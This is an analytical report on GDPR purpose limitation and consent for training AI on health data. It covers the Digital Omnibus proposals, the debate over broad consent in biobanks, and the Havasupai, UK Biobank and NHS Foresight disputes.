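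The new wording of Article 5(1)(b) also makes clear that each controller must compare its reuse with the purpose for which that controller collected the data, whether from the people concerned or from someone else. The insurer would therefore have to compare its reuse with its own reasons for acquiring the recordings. The hospital's purpose would restrict only the hospital's decision to hand them over, so the patients could not rely on it against the insurer.

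### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal's GDPR amendments aim to make the rules clearer and simpler and to help innovation without changing the regulation's core. Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. None of the proposal is law yet, because the Parliament still has to adopt its own position and then negotiate a final text with the Council (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

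The table sets the proposed changes that matter most for training models beside the existing rules. Only the second column is law.

| Question | GDPR in force | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scientific research? | No definition in the articles | Broad definition that includes technological development and permits a commercial interest | Definition based on principles |
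| Legal basis for developing AI | Any of the six, if its conditions are met | New article naming legitimate interests | New article naming legitimate interests |
| Right to object | Article 21, which lets the controller refuse in some cases | Unconditional for AI | Article 21, for AI processing on any legal basis |
| Sensitive data in AI development | Existing Article 9 exceptions only | New exception for AI | New exception, limited to incidental and leftover data |

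#### Research

The Commission wants Article 5(1)(b) to state that reuse for research is compatible independently of Article 6(4). This would end the uncertainty left by the EDPS's advice, and researchers would no longer have to argue about that article's five factors. The change would matter because the Commission also proposed to define research broadly, as work that can support innovation, "such as technological development and demonstration", and that either adds to scientific knowledge or applies it in novel ways. The work would have to aim at society's general knowledge and wellbeing and follow ethical standards, but a commercial interest would not disqualify it.

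Member states first removed the definition. EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), along with the removal of a narrower definition of personal data. In April the Council's chair brought a definition back at the request of several governments, this time based on the principles listed above. It also restored a reference to Article 6(4) to make clear that research needs no separate compatibility test. The preamble to the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps that rule and ties it to the safeguards in Article 89. The draft lets companies do research and use the results commercially, but the controller is expected to justify the research label case by case. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*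 (2026) reports that the October position supports a principle-based definition and exempts research from certain obligations.

On paper, the Council and the Commission differ little about how to treat a research project, but more about which projects count as research. The Council's chair presented independence and verifiable results as limits on the definition, and a secret training run would probably not meet them. The Commission's version includes neither, so a developer could more easily argue that a commercial model counts as research because it applies existing knowledge in a novel way.

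#### Legitimate interests

The proposed article on AI, number 88c in the Commission's text and 88bis in the Council's, would state that a company may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when it develops or operates an AI system. Companies often do so already. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the practice has been legally contested, and the article would give companies legal certainty. White reported that Ireland, which led the final negotiations in the Council, argued that the package as a whole would cut compliance costs and help Europe compete.

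In April the Council's chair had proposed dropping the article, and the explanatory note gave several reasons. Data protection authorities had already confirmed that developers could rely on legitimate interests, so the article would add no legal certainty. The GDPR is meant to apply to every technology alike. Singling out one legal basis could suggest that it ranks above the others, when controllers are supposed to choose the right one for each case. The unconditional right to object in the Commission's text might also be technically hard to honour. Latvia too argued that the GDPR should treat all technologies alike when it opposed a special exception for sensitive data in AI, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026). The EDPB and the EDPS also saw no need for the article. If lawmakers kept it, they wanted clearer rules on weighing interests and on the right to object, according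 to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

The article returned in an Irish draft leaked in September and remained in the October position. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems, who founded the Austrian privacy organisation, called the result a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The organisation argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who had never been their customers and for posts written decades ago. Cornelißen disagrees because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f), so companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned.

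Cornelißen's reading of the reference to Article 6(1)(f) is more natural, and the June draft repeated the condition in its preamble. But noyb also makes a more cautious version of its claim, that companies' interests would "typically" win. That is plausible, because a company would cite the article's endorsement of legitimate interests for AI against a regulator who wanted to stop it from training on old messages.

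The two accounts also address the right to object. Under Article 21, a person can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds. The Commission's version would have removed that exception for AI. The Council relies on the ordinary right, which noyb regards as no safeguard because it exists anyway. The right does already exist for training based on legitimate interests. However, Cornelißen reports that the Council would apply it to AI processing on every legal basis, while Article 21 today does not generally cover processing based on, for example, a contract.

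Neither account settles the question of purpose, because legal basis and compatible purpose are separate requirements. A company that may rely on legitimate interests must still ask whether training is compatible with the reason it collected the data. Someone who messaged a friend on a social network in 2009, for example, gave the company the message to deliver. The new article would strengthen the company's legal basis for training a model on that message, but would not bring training any closer to the original purpose. The company could avoid the compatibility question only if its training counted as research, so the definition of research may matter more for purpose limitation than the article on AI.

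#### Sensitive and pseudonymised data

The case for an exception for sensitive data is that a developer gathering text from millions of web pages will unintentionally collect remarks about people's illnesses or religion, and cannot find every one. Under the Council's position, the developer must try to avoid collecting such data and must delete what it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the developer must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The June draft also let developers protect the data instead of removing it if removal would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model.

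heise's *Digital "Omnibus"* quotes Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member of the European Parliament, questioning the exception by asking whether processing personal data in AI models is automatically safer than processing it in other applications. The Council's limits partly address her objection by excluding data that a developer needs for its purpose. The June draft gave voices as an example. The hospital could not use the exception to train its depression model, because the model depends on the diagnoses. The software company would also struggle to use it, because a developer that knowingly obtains recordings from a psychiatric hospital can hardly call the health information in them incidental.

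The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged but added an article on pseudonymised data. Cornelißen explains that, under this article, such data is not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it, but becomes personal again if the recipient passes it to someone who can. If the software company received transcripts under code numbers and could not trace them, purpose limitation would not restrict its own use of them, including for training a model. The hospital, which holds the key, would still have to test whether it may share them. Recordings could be personal data even for the company, because it might recognise a speaker.

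#### The votes against and the Parliament

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany had wanted an assessment of the new cookie rules and thought sites should be allowed to ask again for consent sooner. Cornelißen adds that Germany considered trade secrets poorly protected. None of these objections concerns purpose limitation. On AI, Germany had pressed for looser rules, including limits on people's rights to information and to the correction of false data, according to noyb's *KI* (2026). AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Germany had also led a group of eight states that asked for more time in June, when the Council first planned to agree its position.

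EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that dangers remain even in the milder drafts. The Parliament could still move the text in either direction. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party and Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats share responsibility for it. Their joint draft report of June 2026 left the Commission's definition of research largely unchanged, but they have since tabled opposing definitions. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, describes Salla's definition as modelled on the OECD's definition of research and development. Kaljurand's definition omits the sentence about commercial interests and covers only autonomous work in the public interest.

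Other amendments state that developing, training and testing AI systems can be research if the general conditions are met, while some from the far left and the far right would exclude AI development altogether. Axel Voss, a German member of Salla's group, wants the law to judge research by its purpose, method and contribution to knowledge, regardless of who carries it out. Some members want no definition of research at all. Wyber, whose organisation speaks for researchers and libraries, objects that this would leave regulators and courts to draw the line case by case, as they do now.

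Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

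## Broad consent to research that has not been planned

The GDPR's research exemption lets an organisation reuse data without asking the people concerned. Biobanks, which store blood, tissue, scans and medical records for future studies, usually do ask, but they ask when a donor joins, often years before anyone designs the studies. Many therefore ask for broad consent, meaning agreement to an area of future research. Bioethicists have argued about this practice for two decades, mostly with laboratory and epidemiological studies in mind. AI training adds a difficulty, because people can later use a model trained on donated data outside the area that the donors agreed to support.

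### Forms of consent

| Form | What a person agrees to | Who decides about a new project |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study with a stated aim | The person, through a new request |
| Broad | Future studies within an agreed area or under agreed rules | Usually an ethics or access committee |
| Blanket | Any future use | Whoever holds the data |
| Dynamic | Projects as they arise, usually through a website or app | The person |
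| Meta-consent | A preferred way of being asked, which can differ by type of research | Depends on what the person chose |

Writers draw the line between broad and blanket consent in different places. The definition in *‘It is an entrustment’*, on genomic research in sub-Saharan Africa, allows broad consent to cover any kind of future research at any time, as long as a governance process is in place. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* also expects limits on the research itself, such as a ban on commercial use. A committee could approve almost any AI project under the first definition, but the consent form might already exclude the project under the second.

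### The ethical argument

Specific consent suits a single experiment with known aims and risks. *Public Attitudes toward Biobanking of Human Biological Material for Research Purposes* explains that it does not suit biobanks, because their samples go to many scientists in different places for many studies. *Patients’ decision to contribute to a biobank* points out that biobanks also keep adding to their collections and link them to other records. Under specific consent, UK Biobank would have to contact all of its roughly half a million participants before each of its many projects.

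In an influential 2006 defence of broad consent, Mats Hansson and colleagues held that it is valid if the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves new studies. On this view, donors need the information that matters to their decision, which need not include a list of experiments if they want to support medical research and trust the safeguards. In *Ethics and biobanks* (2008), Hansson reviewed the literature and concluded that broad consent was becoming the generally preferred solution.

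The philosopher Mark Sheehan argued in 2011 that broad consent can be informed consent, because people can make a considered choice to let others decide for them. A donor who knows who will choose the projects, and by what rules, has enough information to make that choice. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes this as consent to governance rather than directly to research. It adds that donors need to deliberate about joining, because they hand control to a governing group.

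Two months after Hansson's review appeared, Hofmann (2009), in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, rejected the main arguments for broad consent, which were that the benefits are high and the risks low, that it respects autonomy, and that it fits existing practice. He also thought that the proposed conditions were either so strict that they would allow no research or too weak to deal with the real problems. He still accepted that people can authorise future research on material they have donated.

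According to *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, Hofmann's objection concerns information about future risks, while an objection by the legal scholar Timothy Caulfield concerns control. Medical imaging gives Hofmann's point some force, since no consent form from 2006 could have warned donors that a model would one day detect their sex in a retinal photograph. Caulfield argues that respect for self-determination requires giving people control over their own data, and that broad consent does not give them that control.

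Biobanks can partly answer both objections by publishing regular information about current research and letting donors leave. Defenders of broad consent also argue that forbidding it would be paternalistic, since nobody has to take part and some people are happy with it. But the right to leave gives donors only crude control, because someone who welcomes cancer research and dislikes commercial projects can't support the first without also allowing the second.

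Dynamic consent is meant to solve this problem. Jane Kaye and colleagues described it in 2015 as an online interface through which participants receive information, choose projects and change their minds. Participants could still give broad consent or decide case by case. The system depends on people reading and answering requests over many years, and those who are rarely online may drop out.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent to reduce the number of requests. A person would decide in advance how researchers should ask for permission, for example by giving blanket consent for public research on medical records, requiring a specific request for commercial research, and refusing some uses altogether. The philosopher Neil Manson replied in 2019 that meta-consent does not resolve the dispute. One difficulty is that if broad consent is adequate, a biobank that offers nothing else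 wrongs nobody, and if it is inadequate, offering it alongside other options does not make it better. Ploug and Holm could respond that comparing broad consent with the alternatives makes a person's choice better informed.

In *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) treated dynamic consent and meta-consent as technical solutions and found both inadequate. They preferred broader consent combined with sound governance of research.

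### What data protection law allows

The GDPR requires consent to be specific. Recital 33 relaxes this for science, because researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. It allows people to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the research follows recognised ethical standards. People should also be able to consent to only some areas of research or some parts of a project, where the intended purpose permits.

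The United Kingdom has moved this rule from the preamble into the law itself. Under section 68 of the Data (Use and Access) Act, printed in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, consent to an area of research is valid if its breadth is the only reason it fails the usual definition. It must have been impossible to identify the purposes fully when the researchers asked for consent, and the request must fit the ethical standards of the field. People must also be able to consent to only part of the research, as far as its purposes allow. The section has applied since 5 February 2026, according to Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the regulator, the ICO, updated its guidance, *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), in November.

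Ireland's health research rules are more permissive about related topics. Beaumont Ethics' *Broad Consent* quotes them as allowing explicit consent for research in a particular area or "a related area".

The most detailed EU-wide account is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which the EDPB adopted as a draft for consultation on 15 April 2026. The consultation closed on 25 June (Digital Policy Alert, *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*, 2026), and no final version had appeared by early December.

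Under the draft, a consent form that mentions only "scientific research" is too vague. Researchers can define the area of research by field, such as oncology or criminology, or by the result they hope for, such as better treatments from genetic research. The definition must be clear enough for people to understand what they are agreeing to and for the organisation to work out which data it needs. Several organisations can then rely on the same consent, and a project may change in unexpected ways as long as it stays within the area.

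When participants have consented to an area of research, the organisation should check before each project begins that it falls inside that area and matches what participants could reasonably expect, if possible after consulting groups that represent them. If the project fails this check, the organisation should ask for separate consent. The EDPB therefore treats dynamic consent as both a supplement and an alternative to broad consent.

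The organisation should also publish detailed information about projects as they develop, for example on a website, and let participants subscribe to updates so that they can decide whether to withdraw. If a participant withdraws, the organisation must stop processing their data on the basis of that consent, and delete or anonymise the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping it.

Under the draft, organisations should assess whether they need an independent oversight body, a time limit or a neutral trustee to control access, and an existing ethics board may be enough. In the EDPB's own, stricter example, several university hospitals pool coded patient records for research in a broad range of named medical disciplines. An ethics committee must approve every project, and after five years the hospitals stop adding new treatment data unless the patient agrees again. If the network adds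 a discipline, it asks patients about that too.

The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on the draft, tells researchers to distinguish consent under the GDPR from the ethical consent that people give to take part in a study. A biobank whose legal basis is a public task does not need GDPR consent, so the rules on broad consent do not apply to its data processing. Its donors may still have signed a form that describes the research they are joining. The EDPB regards such ethical consent as a possible additional safeguard, so the promises in the form can matter even when consent is not the legal basis.

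### One donated dataset, three models

Suppose that a biobank holds retinal photographs, doctors' letters and diagnoses, and relies under the GDPR on donors' explicit consent to "health research". That phrase is risky because, although narrower than "scientific research", it is much broader than a single field such as oncology. A cautious biobank would name the medical fields it has in mind. We can assume that this one's information leaflet does, and that it includes eye disease and heart disease.

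A university asks to train a model that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack from a retinal photograph. The aim and the task are both medical, and the university intends doctors to use the model. Nobody had thought of the project when the donors signed, but broad consent exists for that situation. If the ethics committee approves the project, the consent very probably covers the training.

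The university then asks to train a foundation model like RETFound on all the photographs, and to publish the weights so that other hospitals can adapt it. This request is harder to judge because the model has no medical task yet. The committee can judge the model by its field instead, and a model meant for detecting disease belongs to health research. Later training to detect kidney disease might be a new project, but it would be easy to connect with what donors expected, provided the leaflet covered it.

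Publishing the weights is a separate decision from training the model. Anyone who downloads them could adapt the model to estimate customers' ages or to help an insurer set prices. The university may say that openness is part of science, and in its draft the EDPB expects researchers to share their results, but it accepts limits on access for reasons such as intellectual property. The university could publish its methods and test results, let other hospitals check the model through hosted access, and keep the weights private. Since it can do the research without releasing them, the committee should ask whether donors would reasonably expect the release, not assume that their consent to the research covers it.

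In the last request, a company wants to add the doctors' letters to the training data of a general language model, which it will sell for office work, programming and conversation. A donor's consent to health research does not cover this, because the company is processing the letters to build a general product. The letters would improve the model's answers to medical questions, but so would almost any text about illness, and if that were enough, "health research" would cover the development of nearly every general-purpose model. The company would therefore need new consent or a different legal basis. If it relied on a different legal basis, it would also have to address whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

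Some of the company's work could still qualify as research. The EDPB gives the example of an imaginary start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits to ethics review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as scientific research and does not object to the start-up using the results commercially. Our company could run a similar study on whether training on doctors' letters reduces medical errors in language models. Broad consent might well cover that study, though not the training run for the commercial product, even if both used the same letters and software.

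The distinction is easy to exploit because the study also produces a trained model. The company could sell that model, like the hospital's depression model, without a compatibility test unless the weights contained personal data. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in November 2026, Science Europe calls for the new legal definition of research to depend on the nature and methods of the work rather than its expected contribution to innovation. This would help an inspector separate the study from the product run, but it would not control what happened to the study's model.

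### Consent to training and consent to later uses

Under the GDPR, donors consent to the processing of their own data. Their consent does not affect whether a clinic may run the heart model on a new patient, unless the model itself contains their data. Donors who agreed to the training have therefore not approved every later use of the model, but the law does not normally require them to.

One can reply that research has always worked like this. People who took part in studies of smoking could not stop insurers from charging smokers more. Scientific knowledge is public, and research would be impossible if participants could veto its applications. This is a good argument against letting each donor veto each application of a model. It would apply equally to a heart-risk formula printed in a journal, which anyone with a calculator can use.

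The comparison between a trained model and a published finding is weaker for foundation models. The finding that smoking causes disease does not let its reader examine anyone. Someone who downloads a model can immediately apply it to a stranger's photograph, or fine-tune it for a task that the original researchers would have refused to study. The developer can also offer the model without giving away the weights, a choice that the discoverer of a fact usually lacks. So it is reasonable to scrutinize the release of a model more closely than the publication of a finding.

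Publishing a trained model especially weakens the governance defence of broad consent, which holds that donors accept uncertainty about future projects because a committee they trust will examine each one. The committee can refuse the next applicant for a dataset, but nobody has to apply to use a model once a university has published its weights. Dynamic consent has the same weakness, because researchers can use an app to ask a donor about the next training project but not about a stranger's use of a model that already exists. All the forms of consent in the biobank debate regulate access to data, so they protect donors' wishes about a model only if someone considers its later uses before training or release.

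A consent form could therefore include separate questions about training a model for health research, releasing the weights outside the biobank's control, and commercial use. Consent to release would still be broad, since nobody could list the later uses, but donors would at least learn that the committee's control ends once the weights are released.

### What participants expect

There is little direct evidence about AI. *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* describes a qualitative study in which participants supported training AI on large medical datasets, with identifying details removed, to predict the risk of stroke. They also accepted an opt-out system, in which researchers use the data unless a person objects. Their support depended on transparency, compliance with ethical and legal rules, a clear health benefit and a real opportunity to opt out. The researchers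 acknowledged that the sample did not reflect the UK's diversity, and most participants had been affected by stroke or a related condition, or knew someone who had. The study supports broad permission for something like the heart model, but it does not test the other two.

In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, patients disagreed about whether AI should analyse their data without consent. Some assumed that agreeing to treatment was enough, others favoured a single broad consent, and some wanted to be asked every time. They worried more about third parties getting their information than about their own care team using it. These patients were mainly discussing AI used in care, so their answers are only indirect evidence of their views on training AI with their data.

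Studies of biobanks and data sharing give larger numbers, though they did not cover AI, and they suggest that many people do not mind being asked only once. Of 176 Irish adults with cancer surveyed in *Research opportunities in precision oncology*, 76% preferred a one-time approval and 24% wanted researchers to ask repeatedly. In focus groups reported in *The research relationship*, UK Biobank participants attached little importance to the details of their original consent. They saw further requests as contrary to their altruistic reasons for joining, and they held the biobank responsible for the continuing ethical work.

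People are much more selective about who uses their data. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* reports which uses Australians who had taken part in a genetic screening project would permit. Of about 4,290 people, 82.2% allowed health and biomedical research and 68.2% allowed research on population and ancestry. While 78.2% allowed use by universities and 59.2% by governments, only 33.7% allowed use by commercial organisations. These choices are more persuasive than answers about an imaginary donor because they concerned the participants' own samples. They suggest that a biobank which treats consent to health research as consent to commercial AI training would go against the wishes of most such donors.

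Donors may also overlook such a permission when a form contains one. *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare* found that 87% of biobank participants at a Canadian hospital remembered discussing the donation of biological material, but only 20% remembered that for-profit drug companies might use it. Yet 78% said that the discussion had given them a sufficient understanding of taking part. Such low recall makes a consent form's sentence about companies weak evidence that donors expect their donations to contribute to a commercial language model, though it does not prove that they would have refused.

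The subject of the research matters as well. When Japanese respondents learned that donated cells might be used in research on brain organoids, small structures of lab-grown brain tissue, 15% would give cells to an institution that used broad consent, 36% would not, and 37% said it would depend. According to *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, those who explained what it depended on most often wanted to know the nature and purpose of the research. Brain organoids are an unusually sensitive topic, so these figures should not be applied to retinal photographs. A much smaller study of 21 users of health-tracking devices, *Self-monitoring of health*, found that 20 would decide based on the purpose of the research, and all of them opposed military use.

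*Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* reports an experiment in which participants judged consent valid whether the donor had received broad or specific information, although specific information scored somewhat higher. Their judgments of whether the process respected the donor depended more on whether the clinic carried out her wishes. For AI, this suggests that it is more important for a biobank to record and follow a donor's limits on use than to explain how each model works. The Australian project shows that a biobank can collect such limits from thousands of people, and the same kind of form could include a question about releasing trained models.

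## Disputes over biobank and health-record data put to new uses

Researchers have repeatedly used donated samples and health records in ways that surprised donors and patients. When the Havasupai Tribe sued a university in Arizona in 2004, a key question was whether a consent form counted for more than what tribe members believed they were agreeing to. Similar disputes followed over UK Biobank's dealings with the insurance industry and, in 2025, over Foresight, a generative model that researchers trained on the records of most people in England, including data the NHS had gathered for work on COVID-19.

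### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai, a small Native American tribe, live in the Grand Canyon and have had very high rates of diabetes. In 1989 some of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, and from 1990 tribe members gave blood, believing that the researchers would look for a genetic cause of the disease. The consent form allowed more than this, describing a study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", the New York Times reported in 2010.

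Markow's laboratory and scientists elsewhere later used the blood for studies of schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research suggested that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, but the Havasupai believe that their people originated in the canyon.

Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe barred the university's researchers from its land and sued the following year. Markow defended the later studies as legitimate science. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled the case, paying $700,000 to 41 tribe members and returning the remaining blood.

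Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether the form or the donors' understanding set the limits of their consent. The form arguably covered research on schizophrenia but not on ancient migration, which is not a disorder. European law would probably have favoured the tribe on both uses, since the Article 29 Working Party's test for vague purposes depends partly on reasonable expectations. Replacing names with code numbers would not have solved the problem, because the findings about inbreeding and origins concerned the whole tribe, including members who had given no blood.

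### UK Biobank and the insurance industry

While planning the project, UK Biobank assured the public that insurance companies would not receive participants' data, even in anonymised form. The Observer, a British newspaper, reported in November 2023 that this assurance had stayed on the project's website until early 2006. The volunteers, recruited between 2006 and 2010, agreed to broader terms that allowed health-related research, which could include research by private companies. According to the newspaper, the leaflets and consent forms did not mention insurers or correct the earlier assurance.

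The Observer found that between 2020 and 2023 UK Biobank gave several companies that work for insurers access to its data. Some of them wanted to build tools to help insurers predict a person's risk of chronic disease. Academics and campaigners regarded this as a breach of trust. UK Biobank replied that its assurance about insurers' access predated recruitment and no longer applied, and that the companies' projects were health research of the kind participants had agreed to support. The ICO said it was considering the matter.

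UK Biobank's consent materials have since passed a review of whether NHS England, which runs the health service in England, could send UK Biobank its participants' family doctor records. Gray (2026), in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, told NHS England's board that a 2025 audit had found the consent process satisfactory and that the organisation's advisory group had judged the materials appropriate, but neither finding concerned insurers.

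UK Biobank had a reasonable case based on the wording of the forms. Predicting who will develop a chronic disease is a medical question, and a company can study it by the same methods as a university. But a phrase such as "health-related research" describes the subject of the work and leaves open who will profit from it. A doctor could use a prediction to treat a person early, while an insurer could use the same prediction to charge that person more. The volunteers faced little danger because the companies received no names. Any harm would fall on future insurance customers, as it would with the hospital's depression model.

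People who remembered the public assurance still had good reason to feel misled. They could only have learned that UK Biobank considered it obsolete by comparing the leaflet with an old web page and noticing what was missing.

### UK Biobank data on commercial platforms

UK Biobank also promised participants that it would remove identifying details before researchers saw their data, and told them that the risk of a breach of confidentiality was very low. medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records and has fiercely criticised UK Biobank, quotes these assurances in *The Adolescent Health Study*.

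In April 2026, reports emerged that someone had listed UK Biobank participants' data on overseas commercial platforms. The data did not include names. According to medConfidential, researchers had been able to download data from the biobank's supposedly secure analysis platform, and the main tables came to only about 20 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick. In *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* (2026), the group had already criticised the biobank over earlier exposures. UK Biobank maintains that it follows the "Five Safes", a widely used checklist for access to sensitive data, and it now refers to restrictions on downloads. medConfidential doubts that these controls are adequate.

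Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, treat the listing as evidence against relying on review before access. They think the central problem was that data had moved out of approved research without permission, and they do not object to sharing with companies or foreign scientists as such. They want oversight to supplement the work of access committees and continue for as long as the data is in use, with institutions answerable for what happens after they grant access. Someone who bought a listed copy could train any model on it without a committee's approval.

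### Foresight

#### What patients and doctors were told

Early in the pandemic, the health secretary directed the NHS's data agency, which has since become part of NHS England, to collect records from family doctors' practices, where most English patients are registered. The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) agreed in April 2020 to support this as a temporary emergency measure. The collection has continued every month since and includes diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and vaccinations.

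NHS England (2026) tells patients that the collection is for COVID-19 purposes, including research and planning related to the disease. It promises to consult the BMA and the RCGP on all access requests, seek advice from its own advisory groups and list recipients in a public register. Research also needs approval from an ethics committee.

NHS England collected the records without asking patients for consent. The health secretary's directions under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave it the power to do so, and practices had a legal duty to supply the records. Patients could object in two ways, but neither offered complete protection. They could use a Type 1 objection to tell their practice not to share their identifiable records for anything except their own care. NHS England agreed to respect these objections, although the law did not require it to. The national data opt-out, which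 covers research and planning more widely, did not stop practices from sending the records. NHS England decides case by case whether to apply the opt-out when sharing the data, and generally does not apply it to work on the COVID-19 outbreak.

The purpose therefore determined who could use the data and also affected whether patients' opt-outs applied. The usual reason for disregarding opt-outs would not apply to a project unrelated to the pandemic.

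#### What the researchers built

The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), obtained access to the records for a consortium studying how COVID-19 and other conditions affect one another. The consortium's agreement with NHS England named sixteen universities as data controllers. The consortium approved projects under this one agreement instead of seeking NHS England's permission for each study. medConfidential puts the number of such projects at more than 100.

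The Foresight project began in 2023. Researchers at University College London and King's College London worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system where approved people can analyse records but not take them away. They treated each patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as a diagnosis, a hospital admission or a vaccination, and trained a model to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that they used Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for others to adapt.

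NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events of some 40,000 types, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers' poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. By either count, the model was trained on records from nearly everyone in England. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided the computing power but had no access to the records or the model.

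*UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides, states that the model could estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary at any point in time. The poster lists possible applications such as forecasting demand for services, identifying high-risk patients and simulating clinical trials. A model trained to predict everything that happens to patients is harder to confine to a single disease, because it learns patterns in COVID-19 together with patterns in heart disease, cancer and childbirth.

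The project's backers announced it in May 2025. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* mentioned hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses as events the model might predict. It also said that the work was restricted to COVID-related research and that the researchers were exploring how to expand it. medConfidential alleges that the organisers barely mentioned this restriction until there was an outcry. However, the restriction was public from the start. Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported it on 8 May, about a month before NHS England paused the project. Even so, readers of the publicity could easily have thought the aim was to predict disease in general.

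#### The doctors' objection

The BMA and the RCGP deal with NHS England on data matters through a joint committee, which wrote in May to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. David Wrigley, a deputy chair of the BMA's committee for English GPs, said that doctors had not known that data collected for COVID-19 research was being used to train an AI model. In a statement from the RCGP (2025), its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that GPs, as controllers of their patients' records, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

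The committee asked for an explanation, and Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that it also wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner and stop processing the data in the meantime. NHS England paused the project at the beginning of June 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review.

A spokesperson told Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) that the research had followed the rules. The spokesperson said the researchers worked under a data sharing agreement that a panel representing GPs had reviewed, and that results could leave the secure system only after a member of NHS staff had checked them. The British Heart Foundation added that members of the public had helped to approve and shape the research.

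NHS England and the doctors could both be right. The minutes of 12 June 2025, in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), list two dates when the GP panel had discussed the consortium's agreement, 24 June 2020 and 28 July 2021. Foresight started about two years after the later meeting. The panel had reviewed an agreement about COVID-19 and other health conditions, but there is no sign that anyone asked it about a generative model trained on everyone's records. NHS England had promised to consult the doctors' organisations on all requests for access, but treating a whole programme as a single request left that promise with almost no effect.

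#### Eight other projects

NHS England also stopped the consortium from starting new projects under the agreement, according to the 5 June minutes in its *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). It sent the eight projects already awaiting a decision to its advisory group, which includes independent specialists and lay members. Foresight was not among these projects, but the group's decisions are the best evidence of what "COVID-19 purposes" meant in practice.

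The group backed four of the projects, including one on the pandemic's impact on stroke and dementia and one comparing the care of patients with an irregular heartbeat before and after the pandemic. The group did not support the other four, which included a study of emergency visits for dental problems and one of hospital use in the last year of life. It usually objected that COVID-19 was not central enough to a project, or that parts of the project went beyond it. In a complaint, medConfidential wrote that the group had rejected a majority, but the NHS England minutes show an even split. Several votes were close, and the group thought the applicants might bring the dental study within scope by revising it.

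Members also asked whether any of the eight projects used AI, advised the controller to find out what people would use the models for after the projects ended, and warned that the training data would no longer be readily available to other scientists who wanted to repeat the work. They accepted the stroke and dementia project's plan to better predict patients' risks but told the researchers to focus on COVID-19.

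Foresight would have been a difficult case for the group. A study testing how well the model predicted the consequences of infection could probably have passed. A plan to predict any diagnosis in the general population would have resembled the projects that failed the group's review, and the model's developers hoped eventually to go beyond COVID-19. The researchers could have put their case to the group, which might have approved a narrower version.

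#### The complaint and the regulator

medConfidential took its complaint to the ICO in July 2025. In medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it argued that a COVID-19 project approved in 2020 could not justify training a foundation model from 2023. It relied partly on the Caldicott principles, the NHS's rules for confidential information, under which the use of a patient's data should not come as a surprise. It concluded that purpose limitation could not have been satisfied if patients had been surprised.

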